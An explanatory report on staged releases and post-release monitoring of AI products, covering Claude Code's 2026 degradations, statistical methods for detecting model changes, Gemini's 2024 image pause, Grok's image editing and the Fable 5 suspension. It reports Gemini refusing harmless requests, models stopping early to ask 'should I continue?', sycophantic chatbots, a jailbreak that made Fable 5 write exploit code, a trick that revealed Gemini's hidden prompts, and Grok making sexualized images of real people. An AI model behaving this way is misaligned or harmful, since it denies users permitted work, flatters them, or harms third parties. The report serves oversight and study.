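An operator who checks the results 20 times during a trial would stop one harmless update in four. Tracking many measures also makes false alarms more likely. If an operator tests 20 unrelated measures once each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Staff who keep getting false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

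Testing only once also causes problems. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) point out in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that an early test misses small faults, while a late one allows large faults to do harm in the meantime. For this reason, developers at Netflix, where the three worked, had been repeatedly running tests designed to be used only once.

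Statisticians have two good ways to limit false alarms when an operator checks the results during a trial. The first is to plan a few checks and require much stronger evidence at the early ones. This makes the trial only slightly larger. In an example in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, one early check raised the maximum size of each group from 500 to at most 519. The second is to use a sequential test, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 5% however often the operator checks. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) developed such tests for online experiments, and Lindon and colleagues adapted them to canary releases. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compared ordinary and sequential tests in a simulation with no real effect, checking the results after every 10 respondents from 100 up to 2,500. The ordinary test produced far too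 many false alarms, while the sequential test's rate stayed below 5%.

An operator may reasonably accept a false alarm rate above 5%, because a false alarm delays an update by a few days, whereas a missed fault reaches everyone. But it should choose the threshold before the trial. Otherwise a manager who wants to launch can dismiss a bad result as noise, or extend the trial until the result looks better.

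For the invented chatbot, the rules might be:

- One confirmed case of a serious harm that the old version never caused stops the trial.
- A sequential test compares the rate of harmful conversations every hour, and the trial stops if the new version is worse.
- The trial stops if measurements stop arriving or exposure reaches an agreed limit.
- The group doesn't grow until a full week has passed and the grader has checked the planned number of conversations, however good the early results look.
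- The engineer on duty can stop the trial alone, but needs a second person's approval to restart it.

Lonkar also recommends naming in advance who has the authority to stop the trial. He would forbid changing the new version during the trial, because the operator would then be monitoring a version it had not tested. A corrected version should start again from the first stage.

### What a larger trial cannot fix

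A larger trial makes a measurement more precise, but it doesn't help if the operator measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did in its A/B test of GPT-4o. Lonkar simulated a related problem, in which the grader overrates new versions so much that harmful ones look better than the old version, though they are worse. In 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series of updates, a rule that trusted the grader accepted at least one harmful version. The number was the same whether each test used 5,000 graded cases or 80,000. Checking the grader against a more reliable method on a separate sample prevented the mistake, but only when that sample was representative. The simulation was purely statistical, and Lonkar hasn't tested the approach on a real agent.

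Adding users also can't make up for a short trial if a harm takes weeks to develop. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Most of them discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. By the end, those with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The effect is small, and a one-day trial isn't designed to find it, even with a million users. An operator could look for such effects by keeping a small random group on the old version for a month or two after the general release and surveying both groups.

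Users may also prefer the version that harms them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk to all three kinds of AI, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was the most popular, chosen by 54.6%, mostly because people felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also found that people preferred sycophantic models even though these could worsen their judgment. Such users won't complain, and they may come back more often. Heavy use isn't a reliable sign of success, either. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people who spent more time per day with a chatbot were slightly lonelier and more dependent on it. They chose how much to use it, though, so the chatbot may not have been the cause.

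Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose an update raises the rate of harmful conversations from 0.10% to 1.10% for 2% of users, who have 2% of the conversations, and changes nothing for the rest. The overall rate rises only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and detecting that increase takes 430,000 conversations per version. An operator that examines that group separately needs fewer than 1,000 of the group's conversations per version, or about 47,000 per version across all users. But the operator has to know which group to examine, and each additional group it tests raises the risk of a false alarm.

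Even a large trial can include too few people from a small group to rule out harm to that group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If 1 user in 1,000 has a certain illness, a trial of 300,000 people includes about 300 of them. If none of them is harmed in a week, their weekly rate of harm could still be as high as 1%. The invented chatbot has 500,000 users with the illness, so up to 5,000 of them could be harmed each week after full release.

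A trial that leaves out a group of users can't put a limit on how common a problem is among them. An operator can easily leave groups out by testing only in English or by relying on volunteers, as OpenAI planned to do in its "alpha" phase. Adding more volunteers won't help if people in a crisis don't volunteer. The operator can instead draw the trial group at random from all users and languages, and use simulated conversations to test situations that are still too rare to appear in the trial.

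## Noticing a fault after release: Claude Code in March and April 2026

A trial can miss a harm that is rare, slow to develop or confined to a few users, so an operator has to keep looking for faults after everyone has the new version. Anthropic found this difficult in 2026, when three changes it made between 4 March and 16 April worsened Claude Code. It began investigating complaints in early March but didn't correct the last fault until 20 April.

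Anthropic explained the faults three days later. They affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork (an agent for office work) and the Agent SDK (a kit for building agents). The API was unaffected, so developers who sent requests directly to the same models didn't have these problems.

### Three changes in seven weeks

| Change | In force | Purpose | Who got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April (34 days) | Shorter waits | People who kept the default |
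| Deletion of earlier reasoning at every turn, through a bug | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) | Cheaper and faster return to idle sessions | People who came back to a session after more than an hour |
| Limit on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April (4 days) | Less wordy output | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

The first change deliberately traded some quality for speed. After Anthropic brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, some users reported that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits on most tasks. The company made medium effort the default and explained why in a message inside the program, but it misjudged how much users would mind the loss of quality.

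The caching fault was an ordinary programming mistake. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can take into account why it took earlier steps. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour or more. Instead, the program repeated the deletion with every request for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block of reasoning.

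Suppose a programmer asks for a fix to some date calculations, and the model works out that it must leave one function alone because the billing code depends on it. The programmer goes to lunch, then comes back and asks for several related fixes. Under the intended design, the model would have lost the morning's reasoning but kept the afternoon's. With the bug, it lost the afternoon's reasoning too, step by step. The conversation still showed which files it had edited, but not why. If the programmer sent a message during a task, the model lost even its reasoning about that task. Users described the result as forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

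The bug also used up customers' allowances faster. The servers can reuse a cached conversation only as far as it matches the stored copy. Each deletion broke the match, so the servers had to process more of the text again. Anthropic believes this caused a separate set of complaints about usage limits running out too quickly.

The third change was a line in the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a test) and 100 words in its final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks without seeing a decline. It later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the line included. Anthropic didn't explain how the word limits could harm programming. Presumably the model uses the text between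 tool calls to note what it has found, and does worse on later steps if those notes are too short.

A drop of this size is easy to miss. If a model's success rate fell from 70% to 67%, an operator would need about 3,800 independent runs with each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing both prompts on the same tasks reduces that number, but a quick check on a few dozen tasks would still be unlikely to detect the drop.

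### Why Anthropic took weeks to find them

The three faults affected different users at different times. Someone who always chose high effort and never left a session idle would have had no trouble until 16 April. Someone who used the default settings and often left sessions idle for long periods would have had two faults at once from 26 March to 7 April, and none from 10 to 16 April. Anthropic therefore received inconsistent complaints, which it couldn't at first distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback.

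Many of Anthropic's own staff used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, which made them less likely to notice the fault. An internal experiment with message queues also made the caching bug harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public version. The faulty code had already passed several human and automated reviews, automated tests, and everyday use by employees. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

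Anthropic described sessions left idle for over an hour as a corner case. But Willison had 11 of them open when he read the explanation, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in recently started ones. Automated tests seldom wait an hour between messages, though an engineer can simulate the wait by setting the test computer's clock forward.

Fortune (2026) reports that some customers canceled their subscriptions in the meantime and that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that publishing the explanation was constructive, but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first fault.

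Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. All three changes were meant to make the model process or write less text, and The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes an industry-wide shortage of computing capacity at the time. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. The caching bug supports that claim because it caused extra processing. The lower default effort is more debatable because Anthropic knowingly accepted a small loss of quality in exchange for speed and lower use of customers' allowances.

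### What one set of session logs showed

The most detailed outside evidence came in April from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. She wrote on GitHub that Claude Code had been getting worse since about February and could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. She posted as "stellaraccident", an account she had earlier linked to on LinkedIn, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. TechRadar reported that her data covered over 6,800 coding sessions and nearly 235,000 tool calls.

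The programmer Ben Vanik posted a report with matching counts, so both probably used the same logs. He had Claude write his report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), from his records of 30 January to 1 April. One of its most useful measures is how many files the model read per edit, since a careful programmer looks at the surrounding code before changing anything.

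| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Anthropic's change that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Lower default effort (4 March) |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Caching bug (26 March) |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

Most of the fall in how much the model read happened before 4 March, though it did read less after that date. Even without the first row, which covers only three days, the figure halved during February. Anthropic's explanation includes no fault from that month. The arrival of Opus 4.6 may account for some of the decline, if Vanik switched to it and it simply worked differently. His own work also changed. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in March, spread over ten projects.

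Vanik's interruptions fit Anthropic's dates better. He stopped the model 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls until 12 February, 5.9 times between 8 and 23 March, and 11.4 times from 24 March to 1 April. The last period largely coincides with the caching bug, and someone who runs many sessions at once is likely to leave some idle. But a user who has stopped trusting a tool may also interrupt it sooner.

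Press reports emphasized a weaker figure. Vanik had written a script that detected phrases such as "should I continue?" and made the model keep working. It fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he added each phrase after the model had used it to stop early, so the script was bound to catch more once he had written it. A fair comparison would be to search the February logs for the same phrases, and the report doesn't make clear whether he did. The total of 173 is also unreliable, since the report's daily counts add up to 176 and its category counts to 149.

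Vanik's report links the decline to Anthropic's decision to hide the model's reasoning from users, which took effect between 5 and 12 March. But hiding the reasoning doesn't shorten it, and Vanik estimates that it had already shrunk by about two thirds in late February, when users could still see it. The estimate uses the length of a coded signature attached to each block of reasoning, which closely tracks the length of the block.

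Anthropic's list of causes may be incomplete too. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, read five transcripts from a user who had complained on the forum Hacker News. Cherny (posting as bcherny) confirmed that every request had used high effort, so the lower default wasn't the cause. The model had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number. He suspected adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason at each turn, and suggested switching it off. The user did so and still got poor results. Anthropic's three published causes don't include adaptive thinking or Claude Code's practice of passing some tasks to the cheaper Haiku model. InfoQ (2026) reported that users had complained about that practice.

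Both the logs and Anthropic's findings indicate that something got worse in March. The logs don't cover the length limit, which came after the last entry, and the February decline remains unexplained. Laurenzo and Vanik were right to complain, but users can't tell from records of their own work whether the model or the work changed.

### How outsiders can detect a change

Complaints alone are poor evidence that a model has changed. In the second half of 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and the company denied having changed it significantly. A developer of another AI product wrote on Hacker News that heavy users always say the model is getting worse. He added that several times he had announced an improvement that failed to go live, and users had immediately praised it.

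The simplest remedy is to repeat the same test regularly. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes how the company Marginlab tests Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day, using the same program that customers use. In January 2026, its tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month. Ofir Press, a co-creator of the SWE-bench coding tests, replied that running 50 tasks once a day was too little and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

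His objection is sound for the daily figures. With 50 tasks and a success rate near 50%, chance alone can move a day's result by 14 percentage points in either direction. A month's 1,500 runs reduce this to about 2.5 points. Press's schedule would reach that precision in a day, but at a much higher cost.

In April, a post on X claimed that Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", meaning deliberately weakened, because its score on a test called BridgeBench had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. BeInCrypto reports that the computer scientist Paul Calcraft found a flaw in the comparison, which was that the earlier score came from 6 tasks and the later one from 30. On the 6 tasks common to both, the model's score had fallen from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that difference came from a single task.

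Statistical tests can detect smaller changes by comparing the model's outputs directly instead of counting correct answers. The tester sends the same prompts at two different times and asks whether one unchanged model could plausibly have written both sets of answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the problem in this way and comes with a million model outputs on which others can try such tests. One suitable measure, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is

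D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

Here S(A, A) is the average similarity between two answers from the earlier set, S(B, B) is the same for the later set, and S(A, B) is the average similarity between an answer from each set. If nothing has changed, answers from different sets are as alike as answers from the same set, and D is close to zero. The tester can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random piles to learn how large D becomes by chance. *You've Changed* (2025) applies a simpler two-sample test to features of the wording.

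These tests can miss changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried to detect when an operator had switched to a quantized model, a copy with its weights stored less precisely to save money. For smaller models, the test usually detected the switch about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. It also did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from a substitute model. An update released to a small share of users could escape notice in the same way.

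A more sensitive approach uses log probabilities, which are scores for how likely each possible next token, or word fragment, is under the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, requested one token at a time and compared the average scores. They could detect a single step of additional training at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods, but only some services provide these scores.

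The newest method, from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's answers. It looks for prompts where the top two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, then sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, as low as possible. If one token's score is higher by g and the temperature is T, the model chooses it e^(g/T) times as often as the other.

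When two tokens are exactly tied, each appears half the time. If an update gave one of them a logit lead of 0.05, it would appear 51% of the time at a temperature of 1, which nobody would notice, but more than 99% of the time at 0.01. A prompt with one clear favorite would return the same token before and after the update, so it would not reveal the change.

The researchers find tied prompts by sending many random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Three attempts reveal a two-way tie 75% of the time. Fewer than 1,500 requests were enough to find suitable prompts on most of the commercial services they tested. Checking for a change then takes few requests, because an unchanged model has only about a 0.2% chance of returning the same token ten times in a row for a tied prompt. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints (points of access to hosted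 models) covering 78 models. In a benchmark of small changes, it was about as accurate as methods that use log probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only answers.

Such a test shows that something has changed, but not whether the model is better or worse. Different hardware can also trigger a positive result. The test wouldn't have helped Claude Code's users in March, because Anthropic's API, where outsiders would normally run it, was unaffected.

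Outsiders therefore also have to test the product that people use, as Marginlab does, but its tracker would probably have missed two of the three faults. The caching bug wouldn't appear in a benchmark task, which presumably runs from start to finish without an hour's break. The length limit lasted four days, and 200 runs in that time could measure the success rate only to within about 7 percentage points. The lower default effort lasted long enough for the tracker to detect a moderate decline, if Marginlab used the default setting.

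### Other faulty updates

Claude Code had a more conventional fault on 31 January 2026, when version 2.1.27 leaked memory, failing to release memory it no longer needed. According to Anthropic's *Some users are experiencing memory leaks in Claude Code 2.1.27* (2026), the company identified the problem at 20:18 UTC and declared it resolved 48 minutes later, telling users to install version 2.1.29. Any user can check how much memory a computer is using, so nobody had to argue about whether the fault was real. By contrast, OpenAI's accidental cut to ChatGPT's Extended thinking time lasted 25 days, during which the service otherwise worked normally.

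Anthropic also apologized for a change to the tool Claude Code uses to ask users questions. Thariq, the engineer responsible, said that questions had been holding up long jobs and that colleagues had liked his solution. He conceded that he should have made the change optional and listed it in the changelog. Users can't tell whether a change is deliberate or a fault if the changelog doesn't mention it.

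The company already knew from 2025 how long such problems can go unnoticed. Willison recorded at the time that new software for running Opus 4.1 degraded the model for 56.5 hours that August. Chauvin and colleagues report that infrastructure bugs the same year affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks.

### Monitoring after release

Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence, with a waiting period. These measures address the length limit well, since broader evaluations did eventually expose it. The company also wants more employees to use the public version. This is sensible, but it might not have revealed the caching bug, because the display change suppressed the bug in most sessions of that version too.

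Better automated code review might have caught the bug. Opus 4.7 found it when Anthropic provided the faulty code along with the related code needed for context, while Opus 4.6 did not. But this was a single test on a bug that engineers already knew about, and it doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in daily use.

An operator can prepare for the remaining faults by deciding in advance what to measure:

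| Signal | Faults it could reveal |
|---|---|
| User interruptions and corrections per 1,000 tool calls | Lower effort, lost reasoning |
| Edits to files that the model hasn't read | Lower effort |
| Share of requests that miss the cache, by length of idle time | Caching bug |
| Nightly test tasks on the public version, some with the clock set forward | Caching bug, large effects of a prompt change |
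| Complaints per 1,000 active users, by version and settings | Any fault that users notice |
| Crashes and memory use | Memory leak |

The cache measure would probably have exposed the bug of 26 March within a day or two. Anthropic expected one cache miss when a user returned to an idle session, but the bug kept causing more on later turns. Misses in resumed sessions would have risen sharply on the day of the release, even though no user could have explained the cause. The rise would have been easier to overlook in an average over all sessions, so the operator should collect each figure separately for different kinds of use.

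An operator that keeps a small random group on the old version to look for slow harms can also use that group to help separate real changes from ordinary complaints, provided its members don't know they are in it. A rumor that the model has become stupid will affect users of both versions about equally, but a real fault will raise complaints and interruptions mainly among those on the new one. This comparison also avoids the main problem with Vanik's logs, because users in both groups take on new projects and get frustrated at similar rates.

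If the groups differ, engineers should try to reproduce the fault with the affected user's exact version, settings and session history. Anthropic said people who used its feedback command or posted reproducible examples made its repairs possible. If the groups don't differ but complaints continue, the operator should check whether the old version has the same fault, or whether the fault is in something both groups share, such as the serving software.

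Anthropic didn't say who can stop a Claude Code release or restore an earlier setting. As in a trial, the engineer on duty should be able to do this alone, without first proving the cause, if the earlier version is safe and still works with the rest of the system. Whoever made the change should help to investigate, but shouldn't be able to decide alone to keep it. If complaints stay above an agreed level for a week without an explanation, the operator should reverse recent changes one at a time, starting with the easiest to undo.

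Under that rule, Anthropic might have restored high effort on about 11 March. The lower default would then have lasted 7 days instead of 34, cutting users' exposure by almost 80%. Some users would again have had longer waits, but they could have chosen medium effort themselves.

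## Switching a function off for everyone: Gemini's images of people in 2024

In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini app was drawing racially diverse Nazis and Founding Fathers. On 22 February, Google turned off image generation of people for all users. The app had been able to make such images for only about three weeks, and Google had no earlier version to go back to. Anthropic, by contrast, repaired Claude Code in 2026 largely by undoing its own changes.

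The fault therefore came with a new feature, not an update to something people already used. The pause was the single change that reached all users at once.

### Google's explanation

The day after the pause, Raghavan, a Google senior vice president whose businesses included Search, gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature, which used its Imagen 2 image model, to avoid violent or sexually explicit pictures and pictures of real people. It had also tuned the feature to show a range of people, because Gemini has users all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity.

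Raghavan described two faults. Google hadn't made exceptions for requests that clearly shouldn't show a range of people, such as those for historical scenes. The model had also become "way more cautious" over time than Google intended, and it treated some harmless requests as sensitive and refused them. He didn't say whether the model became more cautious during the three weeks after launch or earlier, in development.

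A Washington Post article in the Anchorage Daily News (2024) describes the post that drew the most attention. Someone had asked Gemini for a portrait of a Founding Father and received a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with dark skin, all in colonial-era clothing. But Gemini didn't always fail this way. Before the pause, a Post reporter asked for an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and several other ordinary subjects, and got pictures of White people. Nobody outside Google knows how common the bad results were.

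### How Gemini may have altered requests

Raghavan's word "tuning" could refer to training, to instructions or to the code around the model. Reporters mostly suspected that Gemini was rewriting users' requests. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reports that Gemini seemed to add terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" before passing a request to the image model. Part of the evidence came from a user who claimed to have gotten Gemini to describe the process, but a chatbot can make up such a description.

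About two weeks before the pause, an AI expert named Peter Gostev posted a way to make Gemini reveal what it sent to the image model, according to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*. He noticed that Gemini explicitly added different ethnicities. If Google had then tried a few historical requests, it would probably have found the problem before its critics did.

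The most detailed description comes from Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*. He relied on unnamed Google employees and is openly hostile to the company's diversity programs, so his account needs some caution. In outline, he describes these steps:

1. Gemini recognizes that the user wants a picture and sends the request to a smaller language model.
2. The smaller model rewrites it to add diversity. "Show me an auto mechanic" becomes a request for an Asian mechanic in overalls, an African American woman holding a wrench, and so on.
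3. The image model checks the new requests against safety rules, draws the pictures and checks those too.
4. Gemini shows the user the results.

A rewriting model with no exception for history would treat a Founding Father just like a mechanic.

Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, told the Post that this was one possible cause. Another was that Gemini made more pictures than it showed and favored those of people with darker skin. Rewriting seems to explain the headdress better, because an image model would rarely draw one on a Founding Father unless something in the request called for it.

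Raghavan did not confirm either method in his account, and Google declined to answer the Post's questions. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a guide for developers, describes a language model that adds detail to image requests by default. The guide shows that Google uses rewriting in another product, but it doesn't show that Gemini used it to add ethnicities in 2024.

Companies have reasonable motives for altering requests. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* explains that image models learn stereotypes from their training pictures, and that a chatbot often doesn't know what kind of person the user has in mind. Showing several kinds of people makes it more likely that one will suit. OpenAI had introduced a similar technique for its DALL-E image tool in July 2022. Mitchell would rather companies chose better training data, but that costs much more than adding a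 few words to a request.

### Political bias or poor testing?

Many critics saw the pictures as evidence of political bias. Elon Musk called Gemini "woke" and "racist" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). The technology newsletter Stratechery first accused Google of being so timid that it would falsify history to avoid bad press. It then blamed the company's culture after seeing Gemini's written answers, including one in which Gemini wrote that it was hard to say whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality had done more harm. The newsletter argued that Google had come to believe it should tell users what to think, and called on the company to remove employees who used its products for political ends.

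The statistician Nate Silver, quoted in Stratechery, thought Gemini was doing what Google had told it to do. He argued that Google should have foreseen the result because a request for Vikings or hockey players was a "base case, not an edge case".

Google attributed the problem to a tuning error in one product. Raghavan stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Search and from the company's underlying models. He wrote that Google hadn't wanted Gemini to produce inaccurate history or to refuse to draw any particular group. Sergey Brin, Google's cofounder, said the company had "definitely messed up", mostly because it hadn't tested thoroughly. According to Quartz, he also said that Google didn't know why Gemini "leans left in many cases", but that this wasn't intentional.

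Silver was right that the fault was predictable. Anyone testing a feature that varies people's ethnicity should ask it for historical figures. But missing the fault is evidence of poor testing, whatever Google's politics were. Brookings notes that users also criticized Meta's image tool for drawing racially diverse Founding Fathers. Google's culture therefore can't be the whole explanation, although a critic could reply that the two companies share an outlook.

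Gemini's written answers are better evidence for the critics than its images are, because an image setting can't explain the written answers. Raghavan warned that Gemini could be unreliable on "hot-button topics", but he didn't explain why its mistakes would lean one way.

Solana's sources also said that the team had received warnings about "overdiversification" before launch. If so, Google failed mainly in how it handled the warnings, as OpenAI did with testers' doubts about GPT-4o. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, gave Platformer a less sinister explanation. He thought the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that Google's staff probably hadn't been given the resources to do it in the time they had.

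### When images of people returned

Soon after the pause, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he hoped to have the feature back in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks", according to PhoneArena's *Google’s Gemini AI image tool will be up in no time*. It took more than six months. On 28 August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that subscribers to Gemini Advanced, Business and Enterprise would get early access to generating images of people over the coming days, at first only in English.

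The new version used Imagen 3, a newer model. Google said it had made technical improvements, improved its test sets, had people try to provoke bad results, and written clear principles for the product. Gemini still wouldn't make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, pictures of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google didn't say in the announcement whether Gemini still added ethnic terms to requests.

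In October 2024, Google gave all Gemini users access to Imagen 3, but 9to5Google (2024) found that free users still couldn't make pictures of people. That feature began to reach free accounts in February 2025, a year after the pause. Abner Li reported in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* that it worked on only some of the accounts he checked.

### Fixing, narrowing or removing a function

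An operator that finds a fault in a function can leave it running while fixing it, narrow it to exclude the requests that go wrong, or remove it. Google at first left the feature on, saying on Wednesday 21 February that it was working to improve the pictures "immediately". By Thursday morning it had decided to pause the feature.

Google meant to pause only images of people. But Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* reported that Gemini refused to make any images when the magazine tested it that morning. Unless the magazine requested only images of people, the block was wider than Google had announced.

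Ars Technica suggested a narrower repair: telling Gemini not to add diversity when a request had a historical subject. Such requests can be hard to identify, because a request for "a Viking" contains no date and a request for "a doctor" may or may not be about the past. The repair also wouldn't have fixed the needless refusals. If prompt rewriting was the cause, Google could have switched it off, but the stereotypes would have returned.

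A hypothetical example illustrates the tradeoffs of each choice. Suppose users request 1 million pictures of people a day, and 3% of the results are bad. The operator can build a filter that blocks 90% of the requests that would produce bad pictures, but also 5% of the other requests.

| Choice (invented numbers) | Bad pictures a day | Good pictures lost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the function on | 30,000 | 0 |
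| Narrow it with the filter | 3,000 | 48,500 |
| Remove it | 0 | 970,000 |

The filter prevents 27,000 bad pictures but also blocks 48,500 good ones, fewer than two for each bad one. Removing the function prevents only 3,000 more bad pictures and loses another 921,500 good ones, about 307 for each bad one. An operator with a working filter should therefore remove the function only if a bad picture does at least 300 times as much harm as a good picture does good.

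A wrong picture of a Founding Father hardly meets that standard, since most people can see that it's wrong and ignore it. It harmed Google's reputation more than it harmed most users, which probably explains why the company switched the function off. Much of the burden of that decision fell on people who just wanted a picture of someone walking a dog, although they could use another image generator.

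Google had a better case for removal in the first few days, when it presumably had no reliable filter and may not have known why the model was refusing harmless requests. But users lose more the longer the function stays off. In the example, they would lose about 14 million good pictures in two weeks and 182 million from 22 February to 28 August. Google could perhaps have restored pictures of ordinary, modern subjects much sooner.

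Once a function is gone, an operator is under less pressure to bring it back. Users who were getting good results had no reason to write to the company while the function worked, and many will go elsewhere when it stops. When the operator announces the pause, it should therefore set a date for reviewing the decision, and consider at each review whether it can restore part of the function.

### Grok's image editing in January 2026

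The tradeoffs are different when bad results seriously harm people. The German broadcaster DW reported that X and xAI faced a global backlash in January 2026 because Grok was producing sexualized pictures of women and children. The edited photographs often showed real people who had never agreed to this and might not use Grok themselves, so a company that measures only its users' satisfaction would miss the harm to them.

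X first restricted the function for free users, who by 9 January could no longer get pictures by tagging @grok in a public post, according to *Elon Musk’s X Partially Restricts Grok’s Image Editing Amid Deepfake Controversy* (2026). But TechSpot points out that they could still edit images on X's desktop site or by pressing and holding a picture in the X app. The separate Grok app hadn't changed.

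On 14 January, X's safety team announced wider limits in a statement quoted by DW. The team said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for paying subscribers. Only subscribers could now use the account to make or edit images. X also said it was blocking such pictures in places where they were illegal.

The announcement overstated the change. The Washington Times (2026) found the next afternoon that free users could still alter a picture by clicking on it and choosing the edit button. It also reports that staff at The Verge could still make "nudification" edits that day, and that X's statement didn't mention the standalone Grok site.

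X had blocked one route to the function and left others open. It should have put the check at a point that every request passes through, such as just before the servers return a finished picture, and tested every route before announcing the limit. Restricting a tool to subscribers makes abusers easier to identify, but a subscriber can do as much harm with each picture as anyone else. Geoblocking may satisfy a national law, but it doesn't protect people from users in other countries.

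Switching off all editing of photographs of people would have been the better choice here. xAI had disabled the whole @grok account over hateful posts in July 2025, so it was willing to act broadly. Users would have lost many harmless edits, such as a new background for a family picture. But a sexualized picture of a real person can keep circulating after the operator fixes the fault, and preventing one is worth losing 300 harmless edits.

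### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic removed a whole model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026 because the US government had restricted who could use it. Anthropic hadn't found a fault that it considered serious enough to justify a suspension. It had released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

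Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 PM Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) adds that each foreign national would have needed an export license from the Commerce Department.

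The government had thus ordered Anthropic only to narrow access to the models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Admitting only American companies wouldn't have solved the problem, because many of them employ foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers to consider whether they now need controls based on nationality. Such controls would let a company comply with a similar order without a full shutdown, but the company would have to collect identity documents from a great many people.

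Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The model stopped responding at 9:59 PM, more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. The script then received an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8, an older model that the order didn't affect. Having another model available reduced the loss, but a program that requested Fable 5 by name would fail until somebody changed it.

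The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The researchers used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. Every model the company tested, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

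If that comparison is right, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. But Anthropic did the testing itself and had a strong interest in the result. It also says the order gave no specific details of the government's concern, so outsiders have very little government evidence to compare with Anthropic's.

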